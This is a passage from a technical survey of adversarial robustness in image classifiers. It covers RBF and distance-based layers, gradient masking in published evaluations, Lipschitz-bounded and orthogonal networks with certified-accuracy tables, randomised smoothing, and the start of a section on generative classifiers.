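A distance layer that weights every feature equally for every class, as in LeNet-5, draws the same kind of boundary as a linear layer. As in the shallow RBF network, the squared length of the input, here $\|f(x)\|^2$, is the same for every class and cancels. This leaves a linear layer with weights $2\mu_k$ and biases $-\|\mu_k\|^2$, where $\mu_k$ is the centre of class $k$. For example, features (2, 1) have squared distances of 2 and 4 to centres at (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the linear scores are 3 and 1. Softmax gives the same probabilities for the linear scores as for minus the squared distances, because the first class is ahead by 2 in both cases.

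So for a given set of features, changing the label is exactly as hard as with the equivalent linear layer. The distance layer can still help by rejecting images whose features are far from every centre, or by making the earlier layers learn different features. Giving each class its own $A_k$, as Zadeh and colleagues did in their best networks, allows boundaries that a linear layer cannot produce.

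The size of the distances does not show how well a network resists attack. Zadeh and colleagues point out that multiplying $\lambda$ and the last layer's weights by the same factor rescales every distance without changing any label. Their main setting of $\lambda = 550$ therefore does not make a network safer than $\lambda = 5$ would. Resistance depends on how far a small change to the pixels can move the features compared with the gaps between classes. If two centres are 10 apart and an image's features lie exactly on one of them, an attacker has to move the features by at least 5 to change the label. The distance layer does not prevent a change of 0.01 per pixel from moving them that far.

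### When the output is too small to attack

Many RBF networks output $\exp(-d_k)$ instead of the distance $d_k$. Both forms rank the classes in the same order, but they can give a gradient-based attack very different gradients to follow.

At a distance of 150, the output is $\exp(-150)$, or about $7 \times 10^{-66}$. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of the output is

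$$\nabla_x \exp(-d_k) = -\exp(-d_k)\, \nabla_x d_k ,$$

which is also zero, whatever the slope of the distance. FGSM takes the sign of this gradient, gets zero for every pixel and returns the original image. An evaluator who counts that image as correctly classified has measured a rounding error. An attack on $d_k$ itself receives the full gradient and faces no such obstacle.

Distances this large do occur. For SoftML, Zadeh and colleagues derive a threshold that is close to $\lambda/2$ when $\lambda$ is large. In a setting with $\lambda = 550$ that gives about 98% accuracy, the threshold is around 275, and an image just inside it has an output of about $4 \times 10^{-120}$. They present the low confidence of successful adversarial inputs as a strength, with clean images receiving up to $10^{129}$ times as much confidence. But such ratios mostly reflect the choice of $\lambda$, since dividing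 all the distances by ten would greatly shrink the ratio without changing any labels. Zadeh and colleagues don't specify whether their attacks followed the gradient of the distance or of its exponential.

Attackers have exploited the same weakness in other defences. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, drove a network's softmax outputs so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients vanished. Attackers bypassed it by using the logits instead, as *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) recounts. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence that reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. The evaluators suspected that a numerically unstable calculation was blocking the gradients.

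A similar fault may explain much of the gain reported in *Deep Networks with RBF Layers to Prevent Adversarial Examples* (Vidnerová and Neruda, 2018). Vidnerová and Neruda trained ordinary MNIST networks, attached an RBF network to the ten softmax outputs and retrained the combined network for three epochs. Accuracy under FGSM attack rose from 1.95% to 89.21% for a fully connected network and from 8.49% to 74.57% for a convolutional one. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points in both cases.

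These figures are averages over 30 runs at the best of seven starting widths. With much wider units, the fully connected network had 2.56% accuracy under FGSM. With much narrower ones, it had 21.49%, and its clean accuracy fell to 80.94%. Across individual runs at the best width, the convolutional network's accuracy under attack ranged from 53% to 85%.

The RBF network in this design receives only ten probabilities as input. If an attack makes the earlier layers output the probabilities typical of a clean 8, the RBF network must treat the image as a clean 8. The added units therefore cannot correct a confident mistake, though retraining may have changed the earlier layers enough to make such mistakes rarer. Gradients must also pass through both the softmax and the exponential units, and either can shrink them almost to zero. Vidnerová and Neruda used only FGSM, so their results could reflect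 either real resistance or an attack that failed because the gradients were too small. Running PGD on the logits of the original layers to produce a wrong class's typical output would help settle the question.

### RBF blocks between the layers

Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, placed RBF units throughout the network. After each convolutional layer, a block takes the features $f$ at each position in the image and computes

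$$g(f) = \sum_k w_k \exp\!\big(-\beta_k (f-c_k)^\top \Psi^{-1}(f-c_k)\big) + b .$$

Training adjusts the centres $c_k$, the widths $\beta_k$ and the matrix $\Psi$, which determines how much each direction counts, together with the rest of the network. The block's outputs are added as extra channels alongside the original features. Later layers still receive the original features directly, so an attacker may be able to influence the result without going through the RBF units.

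On MNIST, they compared a three-layer convolutional network with and without the blocks.

| Attack | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Ordinary | With RBF blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.30% | 99.42% |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 9.68% | 85.82% |
| Iterative FGSM, 5 steps | 0.3 | 0.70% | 78.87% |
| Momentum attack, 10 steps | 0.3 | 0.51% | 64.25% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.1 | 13.65% | 81.57% |
| SPSA, no gradients | 0.3 | 32.00% | 70.92% |

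The momentum attack is an iterative version of FGSM that carries over part of each earlier step, and SPSA estimates a direction from the network's outputs alone. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues took the accuracy under SPSA as evidence against gradient masking. They also noted that iterative attacks beat FGSM and that larger budgets lowered accuracy, as is normal for a model with useful gradients.

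The comparison between attacks, however, supports the opposite conclusion. On the ordinary network, SPSA was much weaker than every gradient-based attack in the table. With the RBF blocks, it was stronger than both FGSM and its iterative version at the same budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, left accuracy at 98.79% after 50 iterations. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list no size limit for this attack, and without one an attacker can always succeed by turning one digit into another. The attack therefore probably missed adversarial inputs that existed.

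They limited PGD, the strongest standard attack they used, to only a third of the usual perturbation size for MNIST. At the full size, ten steps of the momentum attack reduced the accuracy of the network with RBF blocks to far below the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept under a much longer PGD attack.

They also tested the blocks on medical images. The first task was to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any disease. Five steps of an iterative attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 74% to zero, while the network with RBF blocks still scored 63% or 65%, depending on the norm. However, the test set contained only 200 images, and 107 of them showed no disease. A program that always answered "no disease" would score 53.5% under any attack, so the network with RBF blocks classified 19 or 23 more images correctly than that program would.

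The second task was to outline skin lesions in photographs. The score was the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect overlap with the expert's outline and 0 for no overlap. The table shows the results on 150 images for two common segmentation networks.

| Network | Defence | No attack | 30 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | None | 0.774 | 0.440 |
| U-Net | Adversarial training | 0.670 | 0.670 |
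| U-Net | RBF blocks | 0.778 | 0.725 |
| V-Net | None | 0.807 | 0.387 |
| V-Net | Adversarial training | 0.792 | 0.711 |
| V-Net | RBF blocks | 0.821 | 0.694 |

The blocks outperformed adversarial training on U-Net and did slightly worse on V-Net, and they preserved accuracy on unaltered images better on both. The attack was designed for segmentation networks in general and did not target the RBF units. The results would be a good argument for the design if they also held under an adaptive attack.

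### Fixed centres and stored examples

Other classifiers also measure distance between features but choose the reference points differently. Max-Mahalanobis networks fix the centres in advance and place them as far apart as possible. For $K$ centres of length $C$, the largest equal distance between them is $C\sqrt{2K/(K-1)}$, so ten centres of length 10 are 14.9 apart. Training then only has to pull each image's features towards the right centre.

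Although the centres are far apart in feature space, the boundaries between classes are still linear when the widths are equal, and small pixel changes can still move the features a long way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvented thirteen published defences, including training with Max-Mahalanobis centres, using attacks designed for each one.

Deep nearest-neighbour classifiers store the features of the training images and label a new image by a vote among the closest ones. With thousands of reference points instead of ten, the boundary can take almost any shape. The vote is also hard to attack directly because it has no useful gradient: it stays constant until one neighbour replaces another. An attacker can instead choose training images from a wrong class and move the new image's features towards theirs, since the distance to a chosen image changes smoothly.

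Even comparing raw pixels gives limited protection. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reproduce earlier results for a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST pixels, whose accuracy was 96.9% on clean images, 91% under random noise, 68% under FGSM and 26% under the momentum attack. A deep version has the further weakness that its features may be much easier to move than the pixels.

### A model car that can stop

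Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, used an RBF layer to steer a model car. An RBF layer needs classes, so they divided the steering range into ten classes of 6° each. They put the layer directly after the convolutional layers of DAVE-II, Nvidia's steering network. The car stopped whenever the network gave a probability above 0.6 that the camera image belonged to no class.

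To attack the car, they laid black lines across the track at various angles. Each network drove towards the lines 12 times.

| Outcome | Ordinary network | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Left the lane | 8 | 2 |
| Completed the track | 4 | 3 |
| Stopped safely | not possible | 7 |

The RBF network steered past the lines no better than the ordinary network. Its advantage was that it could stop, which the ordinary network could not. It detected 90.8% of 1,028 camera images with lines, about the same as a separate network trained to spot unusual images (90%), and raised fewer false alarms. It took 44 milliseconds per image, compared with 118 for separate steering and detection networks.

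This is useful evidence about unfamiliar objects on a road, but it shows little about resistance to an attacker who knows the network. The black lines were conspicuous, and nobody had optimised them to keep the features near a centre. Burruss and colleagues did not attack the car's network through its gradients.

They also studied what happens when an attacker tampers with the training data. They put a picture of a yellow sticky note on some traffic signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h signs, so that a network would learn to misread any sign with a note on it. When 35% of the training data carried the false label, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on an ordinary network and almost never on the RBF version. When more than 70% did, both networks failed.

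In his thesis, *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Security Threats*, Burruss tested an RBF version of InceptionV3, a much larger image classifier, against five standard attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner. He concluded that deep RBF networks should replace ordinary classifiers in systems such as self-driving cars.

All these tests of deep RBF networks come from researchers who proposed or adapted the design. A literature search found no independent evaluation of these networks with AutoAttack and no adaptive attack on them. An adaptive attack would not be hard to build. It would use PGD to reduce the input's distance to each wrong centre in turn, from several random starting points, and would succeed only if that centre became the nearest and the distance to it fell below the threshold.

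### Limiting every neuron

Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, applied the idea to every neuron instead of only the last layer. His neuron multiplies an ordinary neuron's output by a Gaussian function of the distance between its input and a centre $c$:

$$y = \varphi\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big) \cdot \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-c\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The neuron's output falls to zero far from its centre. If this happens to every neuron in a layer, a gate makes the next layer output zero too, so the network outputs zero for every class. With a large width $\sigma$, the Gaussian factor is almost 1 near the data, so an existing network can be converted without changing its answers on familiar inputs. Further training then shrinks the widths, because the loss includes a penalty on $\sigma^2$.

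Grezes converted a small MNIST network and trained it for another 100 epochs with a strong penalty. It kept about 97% accuracy on new digits, and FGSM never produced a wrong answer with more than 50% confidence at any perturbation size. This was because the network returned zero for every class on the attacked images, even when FGSM changed the pixels by the smallest step that an 8-bit image allows. Its robust accuracy would therefore be close to zero. Grezes could not explain how the network rejects such slightly altered digits but still recognises new handwriting, which differs far more from the training images.

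Grezes then tested the networks on a harder task, classifying one-second recordings of 30 spoken words, and used stronger attacks. The ordinary and Gaussian networks were all 84% to 86% accurate on test recordings. Most of the Gaussian networks resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack better than the ordinary one, but a converted network with 21 epochs of further training did worse. PGD with up to 50 steps fooled the Gaussian networks as reliably as the ordinary network. He took this as a sign that changing the neuron will not be enough to protect a network.

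## Networks whose sensitivity is limited by construction

Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST digit by the same small amount moves the image √784, or 28, times as far in Euclidean distance as in the max norm. An RBF unit that measures distance in the max norm is therefore less sensitive to such changes than a Euclidean one. In *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, Luca de Alfaro used the max norm to design a unit whose sensitivity does not depend on the size of the image.

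### A unit that responds to one input at a time

The RBFI unit (the I stands for the infinity norm, another name for the max norm) outputs

$$\exp\Big(-\max_i \big(u_i(x_i-w_i)\big)^2\Big),$$

where $w$ is a learned centre and $u_i$ sets how much input $i$ counts. Only the input with the largest scaled distance from its centre affects the output. The unit works roughly like a logical "and", since its output is near 1 only if every input that counts is near its target value. De Alfaro also used a negated version, which outputs 1 minus this value, and alternated the two types in a network with layers of 512, 512, 512 and 10 units.

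To find the steepest slope, let $t = u|x-w|$ for the input that decides the output. The output is $e^{-t^2}$, and its slope with respect to that input is $2ut\,e^{-t^2}$. This is largest at $t = 1/\sqrt{2}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{2/e}\; u \approx 0.86\,u .$$

The unit's steepest slope is $\sqrt{2/e}\,u$, where $u$ is the largest $u_i$. The paper mistakenly prints the square of this, $(2/e)\,u^2$. With $u = 3$, the largest scale de Alfaro allowed in his main network, the correct slope is 2.57, while the printed formula gives 6.62. He seems to have used the correct formula in his calculations, because he lists a sensitivity bound of 43.7 for the four-layer network, and the fourth power of the correct slope is 43.8.

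Neither formula contains the number of inputs. The steepest slope of a Euclidean RBF unit grows with the square root of that number, and that of a linear unit grows in direct proportion. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2026) proved that this constant also grows in proportion to the number of inputs for wide ReLU networks with random weights and no biases, when the change is measured in the max norm. By that rule, an untrained network for ImageNet photographs is 192 times as sensitive as one of the same depth for MNIST digits.

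A bound of 43.7 is far too large to give a useful guarantee. The network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the correct class can lead by at most 1. The bound allows each output to move by $43.7\varepsilon$, so two outputs could close that gap at any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.011. De Alfaro found such bounds unhelpful for comparing architectures. By penalising large weights, he trained ReLU networks with bounds in the low hundreds, but they remained highly vulnerable to FGSM.

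The unit is also hard to train, because the maximum passes a gradient to only one input and the exponential is almost flat far from the centre. De Alfaro therefore trained the network with substitute gradients, which he called pseudogradients. He replaced the true slope of the exponential, $-e^{-z}$, with $-1/\sqrt{1+z}$, where $z$ is the squared distance. At $z = 9$, the largest value possible with $u = 3$, the true slope has size 0.0001 and the substitute has size 0.32. He also passed part of the maximum's gradient to inputs close to the maximum. The network still computes its outputs with the true functions. In a network of this size, accuracy on clean digits was 96.8% with the substitute gradients and 86.4% with the true ones.

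### What the 2018 attacks measured

De Alfaro compared three networks of equal size on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, all trained on clean digits only.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% | 79.36% |
| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 38.78% | 56.57% |
| RBFI | 96.96% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 93.32% | 96.23% |

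The RBFI network classified 93.32% of digits correctly under PGD without adversarial training, but the ReLU network's results show that this PGD attack was weak. Iterative FGSM, which stays within the same budget, left the ReLU network classifying almost no digit correctly, so PGD must have missed adversarial inputs for about two thirds of the digits. De Alfaro's version of PGD followed the gradient itself instead of its sign, and he suggested that it therefore concentrated on the few pixels with the largest gradients.

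Iterative FGSM had a different problem on the RBFI network. Each unit depends on only one of its inputs at a time, so the true gradient of an output leads back through a single unit in each layer to a single pixel. Since the loss depends on ten outputs, its gradient is non-zero at no more than ten of the 784 pixels, and FGSM with true gradients leaves the other pixels unchanged.

The 2018 attacks appear to have used true gradients. Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019), in *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the same design with both true and substitute gradients. Their true-gradient results for FGSM and iterative FGSM match the 2018 figures to the last digit. With substitute gradients, accuracy under iterative FGSM fell from 93.27% to 78.92%, so the original table had overstated the network's resistance to this attack by at least 14 percentage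 points.

Their PGD attack did no better with 100 random starts per image than with 20. It left a ReLU network with 81.20% accuracy, while iterative FGSM again reduced accuracy to 0.06%. An attack designed for these networks could well lower the 78.92% figure.

### Replacing the attack with a proof

Agrawal and colleagues renamed the unit MWD, for "max of weighted distance", and proved a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Their method, interval propagation, works as follows:

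1. Replace each pixel with the range of values the attacker can give it.
2. For each unit in the first layer, compute the lowest and highest output that these ranges allow.
3. Use the resulting ranges as inputs to the next layer, and continue to the last one.
4. Certify the image if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

For example, a unit might have two inputs, with centres at 1 and 0 and scales of 3 and 2. Suppose the pixels are 0.9 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.2. The first pixel can lie between 0.7 and 1, because no pixel can exceed 1. Its exponential is highest at the centre, where it equals 1, and lowest at 0.7, where it equals $\exp(-(3 \times 0.3)^2) = 0.44$. The second pixel can lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so its exponential ranges from $\exp(-(2 \times 0.7)^2) = 0.14$ to $\exp(-(2 \times 0.3)^2) = 0.70$.

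The unit outputs the smaller of the two exponentials, so its minimum is the smaller of their two minimums, 0.14, and its maximum is the smaller of their two maximums, 0.70. On the unaltered pixels, the output is 0.37. A negated unit would range from 0.30 to 0.86.

The rule printed in the paper takes the larger value at both ends of the range. Here that would give a range of 0.44 to 1, which excludes the unit's actual output. This is probably another misprint, but the guarantee holds only if the program used the smaller value at the lower end.

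The method suits these units because an MWD unit's range is never wider than the widest range that any one input allows, whereas in a linear unit the widths add up. Unlike a single Lipschitz constant, the intervals also adapt to each image. If an input's whole range is far from a unit's centre, the exponential is nearly flat there, so the output range is tiny.

Agrawal and colleagues report a proven accuracy above 83% on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. No stronger attack at this $\varepsilon$ can lower that figure, provided the program is correct. The proof takes about two or three times as much computation as classifying the images. For $\varepsilon$ up to 0.2, the proven accuracy was fairly close to the accuracy under their best attacks, so the intervals were not very loose.

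Their comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. For budgets from 0.05 to 0.25, the MWD network's proven accuracy was higher than the accuracy under attack of ReLU networks they had trained on adversarial inputs, but they trained those networks only once, for ten epochs. At the larger budget of 0.3, the convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under PGD, and a network trained for certification had a certified accuracy of 93.32%. The MWD network did well for one trained only on clean digits, but did not match the best results on the dataset. Both papers left convolutional versions for future work, so neither tested the unit on photographs.

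### Distance units without the exponential

A simpler unit outputs the distance itself. In *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), each unit computes the max-norm distance between its input and a learned centre, plus a constant:

$$\|x-w\|_\infty + b .$$

If the input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the max norm, its distance to any point changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so every output of the layer changes by at most $\varepsilon$. These outputs form the next layer's input, which therefore also moves by at most $\varepsilon$ in the max norm. The same argument applies to each layer, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 1 at any depth.

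Euclidean distance does not have this property. For example, a layer may have 100 identical Euclidean units. If its input moves by 0.1 directly away from their centre, every output changes by 0.1. The output vector therefore changes by a Euclidean distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$, ten times the change in the input.

The max-norm network provides a certificate in a single pass. An attacker who changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the top score by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise another by at most $\varepsilon$, so the label cannot change if $\varepsilon$ is less than half the gap between the two highest scores. If those scores are 0.9 and 0.4, no change below 0.25 per pixel can alter the label.

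As with RBFI units, training is difficult because the max norm passes a gradient to only one input. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes the solution, which was to train with $\ell_p$ distances, to which every input contributes. The paper also notes that a large enough network of these units can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs.

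Limiting a network's sensitivity need not reduce its accuracy on the training images. Suppose images of different classes are always at least $s$ apart. A classifier could score each class by minus the distance to the nearest training image of that class. Each score would have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the classifier would label every training image correctly with a certified radius of at least $s/2$. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius for two images of different classes exactly $s$ apart, because it can give their midpoint only one label. But this is a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, which works poorly on new photographs. The difficulty is finding a function with low sensitivity that also generalises.

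### Why the choice of unit matters

Limiting the weights of an ordinary network also limits its sensitivity, but the network may then be unable to represent simple functions. For example, the Boolean function "or" detects whether any of $n$ pixels is white (1) when the rest are black (0). The largest pixel value is 0 if all pixels are black and 1 if any pixel is white. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to this value therefore gives the right answer even if every pixel changes by any amount less than 0.5.

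A linear unit with the same Lipschitz constant must have weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so at least one of the $n$ pixels has a weight of absolute value at most $1/n$. If that pixel is the white one, the unit's outputs for this image and the all-black image differ by at most $1/n$. The threshold can then withstand changes of only $1/(2n)$, or about 0.0006 for 784 pixels.

Adding ReLU units lets a network compute a maximum exactly, as in $\max(a,b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$, but the usual bound on its sensitivity is loose. That bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which for this formula is at least 3 in the max norm, although the true constant is 1. Finding the maximum of 784 pixels takes ten rounds of such comparisons, so the bound grows to at least $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

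Units that sort their inputs avoid this problem. GroupSort divides a layer's values into small groups and puts each group in descending order. With groups of two, (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1). Sorting never increases the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, cites a 2019 proof that GroupSort networks with limited weights can approximate any function of a given Lipschitz constant. The proof covers a single output and the max norm. The tutorial adds that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks regain this ability if each layer adds its result to its input, as in residual networks.

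### Networks that preserve Euclidean length

Most certified results on photographs concern $\ell_2$ budgets. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer in this norm is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Multiplying these factors gives a valid bound for the whole network, but often a loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, and a certificate based on the product would cover only a quarter of the radius it could.

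Orthogonal layers solve this by rotating or reflecting their input, which preserves every distance. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them. The earliest adds a penalty to the loss when the weights are not orthogonal, which makes them only approximately orthogonal. A stricter method trains an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and uses $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ as the layer's weights. This matrix is always orthogonal, and in two dimensions it is a rotation whose angle can take any value during training. The third method starts with orthogonal weights and changes them only by small rotations.

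The activation function should preserve differences too. ReLU maps both (−1, 3) and (−2, 3) to (0, 3), whereas sorting each in descending order gives (3, −1) and (3, −2), which are as far apart as before. A certificate remains valid when differences are lost, but large gaps between class scores become harder to achieve.

If the whole network has Lipschitz constant $L$, a change $\delta$ to the image moves the list of class scores by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The gap between two scores depends on two entries of that list, with weights +1 and −1. These weights form a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, so the gap changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$. The label is therefore safe within a radius of

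$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where the margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. With $L = 1$ and scores of 1.2 and 0.5, the radius is 0.49. To certify an image at 36/255 (about 0.14), the smallest radius in common use, the margin must be at least 0.2.

A large margin does not guarantee protection unless the network's sensitivity has a known limit. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1, using one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. The other network's prediction was certified not to change within a radius of about 0.24.

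If a network has limited sensitivity but tiny margins, its certificates are correct but cover too small a radius to be useful. Training therefore has to reward margins larger than correct classification needs. One common loss is zero only when the correct class leads by at least $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and $\varepsilon$ is the target radius. Increasing the target radius generally lowers clean accuracy, because the network uses its limited sensitivity to widen the margins on easy images rather than to classify harder ones correctly.

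### The best certified accuracies and their cost

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies in its comparison of such networks at most of the radii tested. The network keeps its weights orthogonal by updating them with small rotations. It combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its features one position up, down, left or right.

The shifts replace convolutions, which are severely restricted if they must preserve distances exactly. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1 (assuming the image wraps around at its edges). Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. A blur does not preserve distances, because it removes fine detail and so brings different images closer together. Without the shifts, the network's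 clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$ budgets. AOL is a network from 2022, and BRONet is the strongest earlier design, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. For the last two rows, the training set also included images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Network | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
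|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The first three rows show the trade-off. AOL certifies the most images at the largest radius, but its clean accuracy is 13 points below LipNeXt's. Generated images improve both clean and certified accuracy. With them, a network of 512 million parameters reaches the best clean accuracy, 92.7%, not far below the 95.2% of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network. Without them, further enlarging LipNeXt raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

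Extra training data has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

On ImageNet the cost is much higher.

| Network | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, generated images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
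| LiResNet, an earlier network | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of unaltered photographs even when trained for the smaller radius, far more than ordinary ImageNet networks do. Its certified accuracy at that radius is only half a percentage point higher than BRONet's when BRONet is trained with generated images, although LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. At radius 1, the gain is 8 points.

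Making these networks larger may still help. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve it.

These radii are also small. An $\ell_2$ change of 36/255 spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph alters each pixel value by less than a tenth of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows changes with an $\ell_2$ length of up to about 6.1, 43 times the certified radius. An $\ell_2$ certificate of this size therefore gives almost no guarantee against an $\ell_\infty$ attack at the usual budget.

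Transformers, which underlie many large models, cannot use this approach directly. Their attention layers multiply the input by functions of itself, so their sensitivity has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

### A guarantee without a special architecture

Randomised smoothing provides a similar guarantee for almost any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most common answers, the label is safe within an $\ell_2$ radius of

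$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Averaging over the noise limits how quickly the probabilities can change as the image moves, so smoothing imposes a Lipschitz limit from outside the network.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for $\ell_2$ budgets. Smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network to certify one image, according to Hu and colleagues, and each certificate has a chance of being wrong, typically below 0.1%. A Lipschitz network needs only one pass, and its certificate is deterministic.

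### Certificates that are wrong

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Some programs also estimate the Lipschitz constant instead of fixing it by design. A common method, power iteration, approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. If it underestimates the norm of each of ten layers by 10%, the product is only 35% of the true bound, and the certified radius is almost three times as large as it should be.

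Such errors have occurred in practice. Brau and colleagues describe an examination that found exploitable faults in the reference implementation of GloRo, a widely cited certification method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a larger share. Methods that approach the spectral norm from above avoid this particular fault.

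LipNeXt fixes its Lipschitz constant by design, but Hu and colleagues train it in 16-bit arithmetic and approximate the rotations, restoring exact orthogonality once per pass through the training data. Brau and colleagues caution that the constant's validity therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. Attacks within the certified radius are a useful check, because a single success would prove a certificate wrong.

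## Classifiers that model how each class produces its images

The networks described so far go directly from an image to a label. A generative classifier works the other way round. For each class $y$, it learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability that this class would produce the image $x$, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(c)} .$$

Here $p(y)$ is how common the class is. If all classes are equally common, the classifier picks the one most likely to have produced the image. Ordinary networks, which learn $p(y \mid x)$ directly, are discriminative classifiers.

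### The case for modelling the whole image

A discriminative network can rely on any pattern that separates the classes in training, however faint, and ignore the rest of the image. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) describes the hope that a generative model is harder to fool because it cannot discard any of its input. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that has learned that cats have four legs and two pointed ears, and can check whether an image could have come from those features.

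Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested the related conjecture that adversarial changes push an image away from the region where real images lie. If so, accurate models of the classes should all give the altered image a low probability, which would expose the attack.

Some evidence from outside adversarial research supports the idea. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compared classifiers on five datasets whose test data differ systematically from the training data, so cues that worked in training can mislead. The generative classifiers did best on all five. However, the test inputs were not chosen to exploit a particular classifier, as an attacker's would be.

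The argument is also incomplete, because Bayes' rule depends only on how the classes' probabilities compare. If every class's model assigns the same probability to a patch of sky, that patch doesn't affect the classification, which may still depend on a few pixels.

### Analysis by Synthesis

Schott and colleagues' classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), has one variational autoencoder for each digit. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The autoencoder for 7 trains only on 7s, so its decoder learns to produce many different 7s and, ideally, nothing else.

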